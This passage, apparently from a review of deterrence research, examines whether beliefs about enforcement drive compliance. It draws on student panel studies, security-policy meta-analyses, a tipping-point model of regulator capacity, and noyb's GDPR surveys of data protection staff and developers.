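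To tell whether beliefs about enforcement affect behaviour or behaviour affects beliefs, researchers have to question the same people at least twice. In *Deterrent and Experiential Effects*, Saltzman, Paternoster and colleagues (1982) interviewed 300 university students twice, a year apart, about petty theft, marijuana use and bad cheques. Each time, the students reported what they had done and how likely they thought arrest was. If fear of arrest deters, students who gave high estimates in the first interview should commit fewer offences over the following year. If experience shapes beliefs, students who offended during that year should give lower estimates in the second interview. When students estimated the risk for people in general, the deterrent effect was weak and always smaller than the experiential one. When they estimated their own risk, both effects were modest.

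In *Perceived Risk and Social Control*, Paternoster, Saltzman and colleagues (1983) reanalysed the same interviews using a combined measure of five offences. Perceived risk correlated at −0.33 with offences in the year before the first interview, but at only −0.18 with offences in the year after it. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that higher perceived risk always goes with less offending. Researchers with only a one-off survey would have reported the −0.33 as deterrence. When the researchers allowed for past offending, moral beliefs, the disapproval of friends and family and several other influences, the direct effect of perceived risk was close to zero.

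The estimates themselves also changed. Paternoster, Saltzman and colleagues (1983), in *Estimating Perceptual Stability and Deterrent Effects*, compared the university students with 262 high school students questioned twice, six months apart. In both groups, perceived risk fell for most offences. Among the university students, it fell especially sharply for marijuana and bad cheques, the offences that the most students had committed for the first time. That fits the idea that people learn the most from a first offence without consequences. But these were averages for whole groups, so some of the fall could have come from students growing older or hearing other people's stories.

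Paternoster (1987), reviewing research from 1972 to 1986 in *Deterrent Effect of the Perceived Certainty and Severity of Punishment*, found the same pattern. One-off surveys showed a moderate link between low perceived risk and offending, but the link disappeared in studies that measured beliefs before offending and controlled for other influences.

The repeated interviews also have a weakness. If beliefs can change within six months, an estimate from January may be a poor guide to what the same person believed when deciding whether to steal something in November. A long gap between interviews could therefore hide a real deterrent effect. In *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Certainty and Severity of Punishment Revisited*, Klepper and Nagin (1989) describe growing criticism of these studies' methods. In a later review, Nagin (1998) judged the overall evidence for deterrence much firmer than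 it had been fifteen years earlier. The experiential effect is a good reason to distrust one-off surveys, but it doesn't show that beliefs have no influence on behaviour.

Companies may learn about enforcement differently than students do. A student who never steals gets no new evidence about the risk of arrest, but a company that deletes its old records can still notice that no inspector has come. Both this company and a careless competitor that keeps its records may lower their estimate of the risk of inspection, so a few years without inspections need not create a link between doubt and non-compliance. If an inspector visits the careless company and fails to check the server holding its old records, that company also learns that an inspection can miss a breach. The compliant company can't learn this from its own inspections because it has no breach to miss.

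A second process, rationalisation, requires no new evidence. A team that has skipped the deletion work may find it more comfortable to say "nobody could enforce that rule anyway" than to admit that it put its users at risk. In 1957, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza called such excuses techniques of neutralisation, because they neutralise the guilt that would otherwise hold a person back. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, found that office employees who accepted such excuses more readily also expressed a stronger intention to break computer security rules. This doesn't show that the excuse comes after the breach. In Sykes and Matza's theory, people often have the excuse beforehand, and it makes the breach easier.

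The student interviews give some evidence that offending can change people's attitudes. In *Perceived Risk and Social Control*, the belief that the offences were wrong correlated more strongly with past offending (−0.46) than with later offending (−0.37). Students may have relaxed their standards to fit what they had done, although Paternoster and colleagues caution that their data can't establish the order of events for certain.

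A researcher could try to separate rationalisation from experience by asking a team to estimate the chance that a rule will be enforced, once just before the team ships a product that breaks it and again the next day. No regulator could have reacted overnight, so a sudden drop in the estimate would suggest rationalisation. A slow decline over two years without enforcement would look more like learning from experience. Paying respondents for accurately predicting the number of inspections might also discourage rationalisation.

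Either process can produce a strong correlation between doubt and noncompliance, with the doubt forming after the breach. In a hypothetical group of 100 software teams, all initially believe that a rule is enforceable, but 40 break it because of tight deadlines. A year later, 30 of those 40 doubt that anyone can enforce it, compared with 15 of the 60 that complied. A survey would then find that 67% of the doubters had broken the rule (30 of 45), against 18% of the others (10 of 55), even though doubt had caused none of the breaches. Doubt could still cause breaches the following year, when the 45 doubters decide again whether to comply.

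### How a shared doubt can become true

Doubts about enforcement can also become correct as they spread. Suppose a regulator can punish 50 violators a year and picks them at random. Of the 5,000 companies in a market, 100 will break the rule regardless, and the other 4,900 comply only if they think the annual risk of punishment for violators is above 4%. If only the 100 break the rule, each faces a 50% risk. If doubts spread until 1,250 companies break it, the risk falls to 4%, which is too low to make the others comply.

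| Companies that break the rule | Companies punished | Risk for each violator | What the other 4,900 prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% | To comply |
| 1,250 | 50 | 4% | Neither (the tipping point) |
| 5,000 | 50 | 1% | To break the rule |

If the 4,900 companies expect one another to comply, only 100 violators remain and each faces a 50% risk, so the companies are right to believe the rule is enforceable. If they expect one another to break the rule, all 5,000 break it and the risk falls to 1%, so they are right to believe it is unenforceable. The law and the regulator's budget are the same in both cases. A survey in the second case would find widespread doubt and widespread non-compliance.

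According to Thornton and colleagues, Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, believed that 20% of people will comply with any regulation, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will comply as long as the 5% get caught. In a market of 5,000 companies, 250 would try to evade the rule, and a regulator that could bring 50 cases could punish a fifth of them. If the 75% also broke the rule, there would be 4,000 violators, and the regulator could punish only 1.25% of them.

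Inaccurate beliefs about enforcement can help or hurt compliance. If companies greatly overestimate the risk of enforcement, they may keep complying even though the regulator could not cope with mass disobedience. But if they are all convinced that nobody enforces the rule, they may not notice a modest increase in enforcement.

The regulator could raise compliance by temporarily increasing its capacity. With 5,000 violators, it needs more than 200 cases a year to push the risk above 4%. If 4,900 of them notice and start to comply, five cases a year are enough to keep the risk for the remaining 100 at 5%. Raising the fine from €5 million to €25 million could also work, because it would lower the break-even risk for a €200,000 deletion system from 4% to 0.8%, which is below even the 1% risk.

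A regulator that can't get more money can concentrate its cases on one sector. It could announce that for the next year all 50 will go to food delivery apps, of which there are 100. Each app then has a 50% risk of a case even if they all break the rule, so they should all prefer to comply. The following year the regulator moves on to another sector, keeping perhaps ten cases in reserve. If the delivery apps all relapse, the reserve gives each a 10% risk, which is still above the threshold, but it would not be enough if several sectors relapsed at once. Relapse is a realistic worry, because online tracking has rebounded after a fine.

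The plan works only if the companies hear about it and believe it. More than half of Thornton and colleagues' respondents didn't recognise a major case in their own industry, so a letter to each delivery company would probably achieve more than a press release. The regulator may also do better not to publicise how few cases remain for everyone else. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) suggests that uncertainty about the odds of detection can raise the perceived risk, although its evidence comes from young offenders, not companies.

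Data protection authorities also have less freedom than the regulator in this example, because they have to handle complaints from the public about any sector. If 45 of an authority's 50 cases are complaints about other companies, it has only five left for the delivery apps. If all 100 apps break the rule, each has a 5% risk of facing a case, barely above the threshold.

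## Survey evidence from workplace security and business regulation

The regulator in this example would want to know whether the delivery companies believed its announcement, and whether those that did were the ones that complied. Surveys can include questions on both, and most that do are about office workers and their employers' computer-security policies, such as rules on passwords, copying software and personal use of the internet. The employer writes these rules, monitors the staff and punishes those who break them, so the results may not apply to engineers who must follow a law that a distant authority enforces. Still, there are many of these surveys, and they come fairly close to measuring beliefs about enforceability.

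### What the questionnaires ask

In a typical study, a few hundred employees fill in one questionnaire. They rate their agreement with statements about the chance of detection or punishment and about their own intention to comply. The researcher averages each person's ratings on each topic and checks whether employees who think detection or punishment is more likely also report a stronger intention to comply.

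Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, give examples of these statements, including "Employee computer practices are properly monitored for policy violations" for perceived certainty and "I predict I will change my password within the next week" for intention. Other studies describe an imaginary employee who breaks a policy and ask respondents how likely they would be to do the same. Respondents may answer these questions more honestly because they don't have to say whether they have broken policies themselves.

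The monitoring statement covers only part of an enforceability belief. An employee could strongly agree that the company monitors computers but doubt that anybody reads the logs or punishes the violations they record. A researcher also can't convert "strongly agree" into a probability to compare with a threshold such as the 4% in the deletion example. Because of the word "properly", respondents may partly be rating management. Labels can mislead too, as when Trang and Brendel illustrate the severity of punishment with a statement that the respondent "would probably be sanctioned", which is about likelihood.

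### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and usually gives larger ones more weight. Abed and Weistroffer's *Understanding Deterrence Theory in Security Compliance Behavior* (2016) combined 13 studies and concluded that deterrence has no remarkable effect on employees' compliance. Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy's *Seeing the forest and the trees* (2017) combined 25 studies. A larger version with the same title (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) drew on 95 papers. Trang and Brendel combined 35 studies with 10,547 responses. The table gives the average correlations with compliance. Its figures for the 2019 version come from *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, which lists 53 publications and their findings.

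| Meta-analysis | Size | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abed and Weistroffer, 2016 | 13 studies | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Cram and colleagues, 2017 | 25 studies | 0.41 (detection), 0.33 (punishment) | 0.11 |
| Trang and Brendel, 2019 | 35 studies | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Cram and colleagues, 2019 | 95 papers | 0.30 to 0.50 (detection) | 0.30 to 0.50 |

Guessing which employees comply from their perceived certainty would be only a little more accurate than a coin toss. Squaring Trang and Brendel's correlation of 0.33 gives 0.11, so differences in perceived certainty account for about 11% of the differences in compliance scores. If both scores follow bell curves, about 61 of every 100 employees in the upper half for perceived certainty will also be in the upper half for compliance, compared with 39 of every 100 in the lower half. With Abed and Weistroffer's correlation of 0.19, the share of variation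 falls to under 4%, and the two figures become 56 and 44.

Other beliefs predict compliance at least as well. In the 2017 analysis, Cram and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 for personal norms (whether the respondent thinks the behaviour is right) and 0.54 for the belief that important people want the respondent to comply. Attitude had the highest correlation, 0.57, but it means valuing compliance, and people who say complying is good will naturally say they intend to comply. Beliefs close to achievability did about as well as beliefs about enforcement. The correlation was 0.38 for confidence in one's ability to follow the policy, 0.36 for the presence of things that make compliance easier, and −0.33 for the effort it takes. A separate systematic review of 29 studies found that none of the more than 60 variables it covered stood out, and that each explained only a small part of people's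 behaviour.

The perceived certainty of detection usually predicts compliance better than the severity of punishment does. Two studies in the *summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* cover subjects close to data protection law. Foth (2016) surveyed hospital employees about data protection rules, and Kuo and colleagues (2017) surveyed nurses about the privacy of electronic medical records. In both, respondents who thought detection more likely reported stronger intentions to follow the rules, while the severity of punishment had no significant effect.

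### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of studies. Cram and colleagues' 2017 analysis left out studies of misuse, such as illegally copying software, while Trang and Brendel included them. Severity matters more for misuse. Trang and Brendel's correlation for severity was 0.40 in studies of malicious or partly malicious acts and 0.24 in the rest. But it was 0.28 in their studies of compliance alone, so leaving out misuse can't fully explain why Cram and colleagues found only 0.11.

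The kind of policy may explain more. In the 2017 analysis, severity correlated at 0.29 with compliance with security policies in general, but at only 0.04 with compliance with specific policies, such as a rule on updating anti-virus software. For detection, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.26. A duty to delete old location records is a specific rule, so the lower figures may be more relevant to it. However, Trang and Brendel made a similar comparison and found no significant difference.

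Abed and Weistroffer's low estimates deserve the least weight. They report an average correlation of 0.19 for certainty, which is impossible if the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.33, as they also report. Perhaps the range covers only the studies with significant results. Their margins of error are also much too small, apparently because they forgot to take a square root. Correcting this raises the margin for certainty from less than 0.001 to about 0.03.

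The meta-analyses also draw on some of the same studies. Abed and Weistroffer used nine articles, at least four of which also appear in both the 2017 analysis and Trang and Brendel's, so similar results from the three teams are not three independent confirmations.

The correlation for certainty varies between settings. After allowing for random error, Trang and Brendel estimate that it is between 0.11 and 0.56 in the middle 80% of settings. It averaged 0.56 in countries where people more readily accept unequal power, such as China and South Korea, and 0.29 in countries where they accept it less, such as the United States and Germany. Only eight results came from the first group, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the correlation in a European company is probably nearer to 0.29.

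The effect also depends on the person. Jaeger and colleagues (2021) found that employees who liked their company's policy complied mainly because of their personal norms, while sanctions influenced those who disliked the policy but followed it anyway. Liu and colleagues (2022) found that expecting punishment mattered more for employees with little commitment. Li and colleagues (2010) found that severe penalties encouraged compliance only among people with very weak personal norms against misusing the internet. Among everyone else, harsher penalties were associated with weaker intentions to comply. All three results are listed in the *summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*. They fit the idea that beliefs about enforcement have no effect on people who already have enough other reasons to comply. Li and colleagues' result also fits Tyler's warning that heavy control can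 weaken commitment.

Siponen and colleagues instead counted how many studies support deterrence, and found full support in fewer than half of their 67 studies. This count looks worse for deterrence than the averages do, partly because small studies often miss weak effects. If the true correlation were 0.15, a survey of 100 people would find a statistically significant result only about a third of the time, while a survey of 600 would find one about 96% of the time. The samples in Trang and Brendel's analysis ranged from 71 to 613 people, so even if the true effect were the same everywhere, only some of these surveys would detect it.

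Studies also differ in which other factors they control for. Herath and Rao (2009) surveyed 312 people and found that those who expected more severe punishment had weaker intentions to comply. Yet Trang and Brendel list a positive correlation of about 0.25 between severity and compliance in the same data. Both results can be correct, because Herath and Rao estimated the effect of severity among people with similar views on the certainty of detection and the social pressure to comply, while the correlation compares everybody. Employees who expect severe punishment may also work where detection is likely and colleagues care about security, which could explain their stronger intentions. Similarly, Son (2011) found that neither certainty nor severity had a significant effect after controlling for whether employees thought the policy was legitimate and whether they shared its values.

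Researchers disagree about whether deterrence theory suits ordinary security rules. Willison and colleagues (2018) argued that the theory was about crime and antisocial behaviour, and that researchers had stretched it to cover harmless rule-breaking. Siponen and colleagues reject this as a general limit. They point out that sanctions can deter breaches of contract, which need not be crimes, and that several studies found effects on personal internet use at work. They think much depends on whether an employer punishes the behaviour. A navy or a bank may take a weak password seriously, while a university department may not care.

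### Disapproval from colleagues

Formal sanctions are penalties that an organisation officially imposes. Informal sanctions include losing colleagues' respect or damaging one's chances of promotion. Trang and Brendel found almost the same correlations for the certainty of informal sanctions (0.31) and formal ones (0.33). For severity, the correlations were 0.23 for informal sanctions and 0.29 for formal ones. However, the results for informal sanctions come from only four correlations and 976 people, so Trang and Brendel could easily have missed a moderate difference.

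Several studies that measured both formal and informal sanctions found that informal ones mattered more. Guo and Yuan (2012) found that disapproval from a person's workgroup deterred security violations, but that the organisation's own sanctions had no significant effect once they took the workgroup and the person's own guilt into account. Johnston and colleagues (2015) found effects for informal sanctions but not formal ones. However, Silic and colleagues (2017) found that neither kind deterred "shadow IT", the use of software that the employer hasn't approved. All three studies, which are listed in the *summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, relied on what employees said about themselves.

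The questions about informal sanctions often leave out the chance of detection. In one example that Trang and Brendel give, employees are asked how likely they would be to harm their chances of promotion if management learned that they had violated the policy. An employee could be certain of that harm but believe that management will never find out. The answer measures the reaction employees expect if a breach is discovered, so a researcher needs a separate question about the chance of discovery.

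A developer's colleagues are often better placed than a regulator to notice a breach. A developer might put the chance of a regulator's visit at 1% but the chance of an awkward conversation with a colleague at 60%. Researchers who asked only about the regulator would wrongly conclude that this developer expects almost no consequences for a breach.

### Rules that staff see as compulsory

Boss and colleagues (2009), whose study Cram and colleagues included in their 2017 analysis, examined "mandatoriness", meaning whether employees see a security policy as compulsory. This differs from believing that the policy can be enforced. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at 3 a.m. sees the rule as compulsory but doesn't expect anyone to enforce it. The reverse can happen in an office, where employees may know that the company logs their web browsing but treat the limits on personal use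 as advice.

Measures of detection certainty and mandatoriness are easy to mix up, since monitoring is one way an employer shows that it takes a rule seriously. Cram and colleagues seem to have mixed them up in 2017. Their comparison of general and specific policies labels the same results "mandatoriness" in the table and "detection certainty" in the text. If some of the answers behind the 0.41 were about whether the rule is compulsory, that figure is weaker evidence about fear of detection than it appears, since employees may follow a rule simply because it's clearly part of the job.

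A company could test this in much the same way as the effect of social norms. It could remind a random half of its staff that a policy is compulsory, without mentioning monitoring, and check whether their compliance rises while their estimates of the chance of being caught stay the same.

### A survey of software developers

Most of the surveys so far cover employees in general. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2025), in *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL*, surveyed 863 people who write code in organisations with more than one employee, a group much closer to the practitioners in question. The developers reported which of 12 common secure-coding practices their organisation used, which gave it a score from 0 to 12, and answered 12 questions about its security culture.

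Seven of the culture questions formed a group that Ryan and colleagues call "environment", covering matters such as how highly the team prioritises security, how much support the employer gives and how much time the developer spends on security. Among the 539 developers who answered all the culture questions, the environment score had a correlation of 0.63 with the practice score. It therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in practice scores, nearly four times the share for perceived certainty in Trang and Brendel's analysis. Developers' enjoyment of secure coding had a correlation of only 0.11 with the practice score, and their interest in it 0.20.

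But the 0.63 correlation is not evidence about enforceability beliefs, because none of the 12 culture questions covers the chance that anybody will detect or punish insecure code. Part of the correlation is also nearly automatic, since organisations with security tools and staff who spend hours on security every week will usually have more security practices. The survey measures safety practice and general culture, and developers in a strong culture might be confident about enforcement, indifferent to it or convinced it never happens.

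The survey shows why researchers need to measure culture alongside beliefs about enforcement. A manager who cares about security may pay for tools, talk about security in meetings and check people's work. Developers on that team will report more secure coding and rate detection as more likely, even if fear of detection does not influence them. Organisation size could have a similar effect. The practice score correlated with the number of developers in the organisation (r = 0.32), and a large organisation can also afford more monitoring.

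Ryan and colleagues also asked developers which aspects of security they considered most important, allowing several answers. Data protection was the most common answer, at 83%, while only 26% chose passing external compliance checks. These answers suggest that many developers have reasons to code securely other than passing inspections, though choosing data protection also makes respondents look better.

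A security breach doesn't always change an organisation's priorities. About 30% of respondents said their workplace had experienced one. In almost half of the cases where they described the effect, secure coding had improved only briefly or not at all. If a breach at their own workplace can have so little lasting effect, a fine against another company may well have even less.

### One person answering both questions

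In almost all of these surveys, the same person reports the belief and the behaviour, usually on the same day and on similar scales. Anything that pushes both answers in the same direction creates a correlation between them, a problem called same-source bias. For example, some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and a person pleased with their employer may say both that it monitors staff properly and that they follow the rules.

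A simple model gives an idea of the possible size of the bias. Suppose each answer combines the person's real opinion with a general tendency to give favourable answers, and that this tendency accounts for 20% of the variation in each. Two completely unrelated opinions will then have a correlation of 0.20. If the survey shows a correlation of 0.33, the correlation between the real opinions is

(0.33 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.16

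which accounts for less than 3% of the variation instead of 11%. The 20% is invented, and the true figure will differ from one survey to another. But it shows that a moderate bias could account for half of the correlation.

The meta-analyses correct for measurement error, which can enlarge this problem. Random error in questionnaire answers tends to weaken correlations, so researchers raise the correlation to estimate what it would be without that error. If both scales have a reliability of 0.82 (where 1 means no random error), a raw correlation of 0.27 becomes 0.27 / 0.82, or about 0.33. This makes sense for random error, but if part of the 0.27 came from respondents' general favourability, the correction raises that part too.

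One of Trang and Brendel's results seems to reflect this bias. They expected certainty to predict rule-breaking better than compliance, but found the opposite, with an average correlation of 0.41 in studies of compliance and 0.27 in studies of violations. Someone who agrees with everything will report a high chance of detection and a strong intention to comply or to violate, whichever the survey asks about. This makes deterrence look stronger in studies of compliance and weaker in studies of violations. Trang and Brendel suggest another explanation, that people take fewer risks when they see compliance as a gain. The bias can't fully explain the result, because severity showed no such gap (0.28 for compliance and 0.32 for violations).

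Researchers can reduce the bias by asking about beliefs and behaviour on different days, or by mixing statements that favour compliance with statements that oppose it. Neither method measures behaviour directly. Of the 53 publications in the *summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, 49 used only self-reported data. One combined self-reports with observation, two used archival records, and one was a meta-analysis.

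Researchers sometimes describe questionnaire answers as "actual" or "real" behaviour. Cram and colleagues say that five of the 25 studies in their 2017 analysis measured "actual compliance", but those studies used statements such as "I comply with the policy". Trang and Brendel found no significant difference between studies of imaginary employees and studies of "real" behaviour, and they conclude that scenarios are an adequate substitute. But their "real" studies also used questionnaires, some of which asked what respondents expected to do in future. The comparison therefore shows that two kinds of survey question give similar results, but not that either predicts conduct. In the hospital phishing test described earlier, stated intention had no significant link with clicking.

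Siponen and colleagues raise further problems with one-off surveys. Employees' beliefs about sanctions change with experience, so a single questionnaire may mix new recruits who have heard only the official warnings with long-serving staff who have watched people ignore them for years. Such a survey also can't rule out that past breaches lowered the perceived risk of punishment. And most surveys don't distinguish employees who have been punished from those who have only seen colleagues punished, though the two groups learned about enforcement in different ways.

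Another gap, which Siponen and colleagues note, is that surveys may ask whether the company has guidelines on computer use but not whether employees know which acts the guidelines forbid and what the penalties are. A developer who doesn't know that keeping old records breaks a rule may sincerely report a strong intention to comply and a high risk that violators will be caught. These answers would count as evidence for deterrence even though the developer was still keeping the records.

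A few studies have used records of behaviour. Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) examined archival data on "cyberloafing", the personal use of the internet at work, after a company punished people who broke its policy. According to the *summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, the punishments affected both the offenders and other employees for at least three months, until the data ended. The study had no control group, so something else at the company might have contributed. Browsing records also can't show whether employees had become more afraid of punishment or had learned that the company took the rule seriously. The surveys do record beliefs, but they don't record behaviour.

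### Checking the beliefs of regulated businesses

Braithwaite and Makkai's nursing-home study avoids much of the same-source problem because it used government inspectors' ratings of compliance. It also measured enforceability beliefs more precisely than the office surveys do, yet those beliefs were only weakly related to compliance. In a sample of 410, a correlation of about 0.1 is statistically significant, so the study should have easily detected a link as strong as the average in the office surveys.

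Same-source bias is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the office surveys compare a person's beliefs with that person's own intentions, while the inspectors' ratings depended on everyone who worked in the home. A fair test of the bias would compare self-reports with inspectors' ratings in the same homes, at each level of risk the directors estimated.

Thornton and colleagues' survey of environmental compliance staff took both answers from the same person, yet found no link between a higher perceived risk of detection and fines and having taken action after hearing of a penalty elsewhere. So same-source surveys don't always produce a correlation. The type of question may matter, because a respondent's general mood will probably have less effect on a fairly specific factual answer, such as whether the firm reviewed its procedures after hearing about a penalty, than on a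 rating of "I intend to comply". But the question doesn't capture compliance by firms that already followed the rules because they feared a fine and had nothing left to change. They would report a high risk and no new action, which could hide a real deterrent effect.

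## Software teams and data protection staff under the GDPR

Companies covered by the GDPR have less reason to expect an inspection than the nursing-home directors in Braithwaite and Makkai's study, who knew that inspectors would come. In January 2024 the campaign group noyb wrote that it had brought more than 800 cases and had not seen any authority inspect a company on site. Two months earlier, it had surveyed people who work on data protection inside companies, and one question came close to measuring whether they believed the rules could be enforced.

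### What data protection staff told noyb

noyb analysed 1,048 responses to a questionnaire with 65 questions. Most respondents were data protection officers or other compliance staff. Only 22.9% agreed that decision makers see a significant risk of enforcement. Some of the others may have had no opinion, so it would be wrong to conclude that 77.1% disagreed. "Significant" is also vague. One manager might call a 3% risk of a €5 million fine significant, while another might ignore it.

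Most respondents thought that fines work when authorities impose them, with 67.4% saying that a fine against their own company would influence decision makers to comply more and 61.5% saying the same about high fines against other organisations. In addition, 52% said that another company's loss of reputation has a positive effect on their own company. Respondents thought official advice was much less influential, with 46% saying that guidelines from the EDPB, the board of national authorities, are not influential and 23% calling them somewhat influential.

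If fines against others influence most companies, why did so few respondents say that decision makers see a significant risk? *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* reports that authorities had already imposed thousands of GDPR fines totalling more than €2.5 billion. Managers may never hear about most of these fines, since many authorities publish their decisions selectively or, as in Germany, often not at all. Or they may hear about them but assume that authorities only pursue technology giants. A company can also learn from a fine that some practice is illegal without anyone there feeling at risk. Or respondents may have overestimated how strongly managers react to fines. Comparing countries where authorities publish their decisions with countries where they don't would be a fairly easy way to test whether a lack of publicity is the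 problem.

In the survey's best-known result, 74.4% of respondents thought authorities would find "relevant violations" if they inspected an average company that handles user data. This figure doesn't measure the share of companies with violations. If 60% of companies had a relevant violation, every respondent could correctly say that a typical company has one. The result is also compatible with a lot of compliance. In the same survey, 59% thought most companies "mostly" comply with the GDPR's core rules, and most respondents believed the law had significantly improved how companies handle personal data.

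The 22.9% and the 74.4% together don't show that companies break the law because their managers aren't afraid, since both percentages would be the same even if the unafraid managers ran the most compliant companies. To connect belief with compliance, researchers would have to ask each officer about both at the same company, for example whether the managers expect an inspection and whether the company still holds records that it should have deleted. The answers could still have the same-source bias of the workplace surveys.

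### How much weight the answers can bear

noyb describes the answers as "reliable and objective data", but they are opinions, and the group has a stake in them. It concluded from them that tougher enforcement is the only realistic solution. It also recruited respondents through its own channels, so people who already shared its view were probably more likely to take part. Data protection officers have an interest of their own, because an officer's warnings carry more weight in budget meetings when managers believe in fines.

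Some of the answers are more reliable than others. An officer knows first-hand whether the sales department has asked for less compliance, but has to infer what managers believe about enforcement, often from the reasons they give for turning down a request, which may be rationalisations. An officer who has worked at only one or two companies can do little more than guess about the average company.

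Nearly two thirds of firms in the US survey and 14% in the Oregon survey said they had acted on news of a penalty elsewhere. The 61.5% figure is consistent with both, because "influence" could cover anything from an email expressing concern to a new deletion system. For the same reason, it doesn't show what share of companies would fix a violation.

noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* reports a follow-up survey from July 2025. The group recruited people through social media and a newsletter with more than 13,000 business subscribers. It received 1,190 responses and analysed 510, after excluding people who had answered fewer than three quarters of the questions or whose companies the GDPR doesn't cover. Most of the 510 worked in organisations with at least 500 employees, while most European companies are far smaller. The follow-up gives no figure for perceived enforcement risk, so it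 can't show whether the 22.9% has changed.

The data protection officers in noyb's survey estimated how much time they spend on each GDPR duty, and on average their estimates added up to far more hours than anyone could work in a week. noyb acknowledges this and uses the estimates only to compare duties. If officers misjudge their own working time this badly, their impressions of what other people fear need at least as much caution.

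### Pressure from sales, managers and suppliers

The 2023 survey is more reliable when respondents describe their own working lives. Sales and marketing staff had pressed 46% of them to limit compliance, and 32% felt pressure from senior managers. Some will have experienced both, so the share who felt pressure from at least one group is between 46% and 78%. When respondents wanted improvements, 56% found it difficult to convince the marketing department and 38.5% had problems with senior management, noyb reports.

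Marketing staff can resist deleting old records without having any view about enforcement. In the earlier example, a company could avoid a 4% risk of a €5 million fine by spending €200,000 on a system that deletes these records. If the marketing department points out that the records would bring in €300,000 of advertising profit, the total cost of deletion rises to €500,000, and the risk of a fine has to exceed 10% to justify it. A manager who puts the risk at 6% would have paid for the system before marketing objected but won't afterwards, even though nobody's belief about enforcement has changed.

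Doubt about enforcement therefore probably matters most among the senior managers who settle such disputes. If the manager in the example had put the risk at 12%, marketing would have lost the argument. Researchers could test whether doubt contributes to the pressure by asking data protection officers every month how hard sales staff are pressing. If sales staff stopped pressing for a while after a competitor was fined, fear would be a plausible reason, but if they pressed just as hard, their sales targets would be a better explanation.

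The campaign for more enforcement might increase practitioners' doubts about whether the rules can be enforced. *Revealed*, an article in the trade publication Decision Marketing, reported the 67.4% figure under a headline about just 1.3% of GDPR investigations leading to a fine. A marketing manager who reads it will learn that fines change behaviour and that they are rare, but may well pass on only the second point to colleagues.

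Suppliers are another obstacle. In the 2023 survey, 51% of respondents found it difficult to convince suppliers from outside the EU and its close partners to provide compliant products. The GDPR requires a company to have a contract with any supplier that handles personal data on its behalf, such as a cloud provider. In the 2025 survey, 85% agreed that suppliers often have more market power in these relationships, and 80.4% saw the contracts as hardly enforceable and mere "paper compliance". noyb explains that the supplier usually writes the contract and may add clauses that make it very expensive for customers to use their rights, or that send any dispute to a US court.

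This doubt is about the customer's power over its supplier, not an authority's power over the company. The fitness-app company may have a contractual right to check that its cloud provider deletes old location records from its backups, but it won't check if doing so would cost more than a year of hosting. It will still sign the contract, because the law requires one. The doubt therefore affects only whether anyone verifies what the supplier does. Of the respondents, 84.7% said that a direct legal duty on suppliers would make enforcement more likely.

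### What developers say about enforcement

Four studies give an idea of how often enforcement comes up when software practitioners talk about compliance, although none checked whether the participants' own software complied. Kempe and Massey, in *Perspectives on Regulatory Compliance in Software Engineering*, interviewed 15 practitioners from 13 organisations in late 2020 and early 2021. Kempe's 2024 work, discussed earlier, appears to draw on the same interviews, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. Franke and colleagues surveyed 56 developers of open-source software. Saha, Stäcker and colleagues, in *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy*, interviewed 15 developers in the EU and the UK about keeping privacy policies accurate. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed 14 people in the EU who work on machine-learning systems or on compliance.

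| Study | How enforcement came up | Other reasons for compliance work |
|---|---|---|
| Kempe and Massey | No quoted participant gives fines as a reason | Access to markets, customers' trust, fear of bad press |
| Franke and colleagues | At least one respondent mentioned fines when asked about the law's impact | The questions were about effects and difficulties, not motives |
| Saha and colleagues | Two developers mentioned a warning notice or lawsuits, though no prepared question was about penalties | Reputation, demands from clients |
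| Wang and Groth | Most participants cited pressures such as audits, legal duties and fear of fines, but the interviewers asked some of them about motives | Personal responsibility, leaders' expectations, workplace culture |

The people who mentioned penalties had very different ones in mind. A senior developer at a German property company told Saha and colleagues that if a new tool had gone online without the legal department's knowledge, it could have led to a €10,000 warning notice, and the developers would probably have got the blame. A data analyst at a transport company with between 500 and 1,000 employees told Wang and Groth that "GDPR fines are real" and that a big one would probably bankrupt a small company like theirs. If the company's turnover is €100 million, the maximum fine is €20 million, so the worry isn't absurd, though the GDPR also requires fines to be proportionate.

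The developer worried about a modest penalty for a single oversight, and the analyst worried about a ruinous one. Neither said how likely such a penalty was. "Fear of fines" describes both, but news that authorities had begun issuing many small fines might alarm the developer and reassure the analyst.

Developers may also fail to notice enforcement at their own company. The same German developer said that the legal department sometimes asks the team to remove material from the website as quickly as possible. The developer suspected that some of these requests might follow a warning letter, but wasn't sure the lawyers would say so. An engineer could therefore remove material because of enforcement without knowing it, and still believe that the rules aren't enforced.

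Kempe and Massey's participants had little need to form beliefs about regulators, because their own companies checked for compliance. Thirteen of the 15 said that the internal release process, in which several people must approve a product, served to ensure compliance and catch mistakes. At one large technology company, even a slight colour change in an email goes through every level of review. A developer at a finance company was happy for specialists to work out the law and "just tell me what to do". This developer did worry about consequences, but gave the example of a magazine reporting that hackers had broken into the company, which would hurt its profits.

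In such companies, enforcement may have influenced whoever set up the release process years ago, and the developers now comply without thinking about it. The process may also have been prompted by something other than fines. One healthcare developer said the team had created a compliance group after a big mistake and a major change in regulation. Another participant said that technology suppliers without certification under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, have no access to a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

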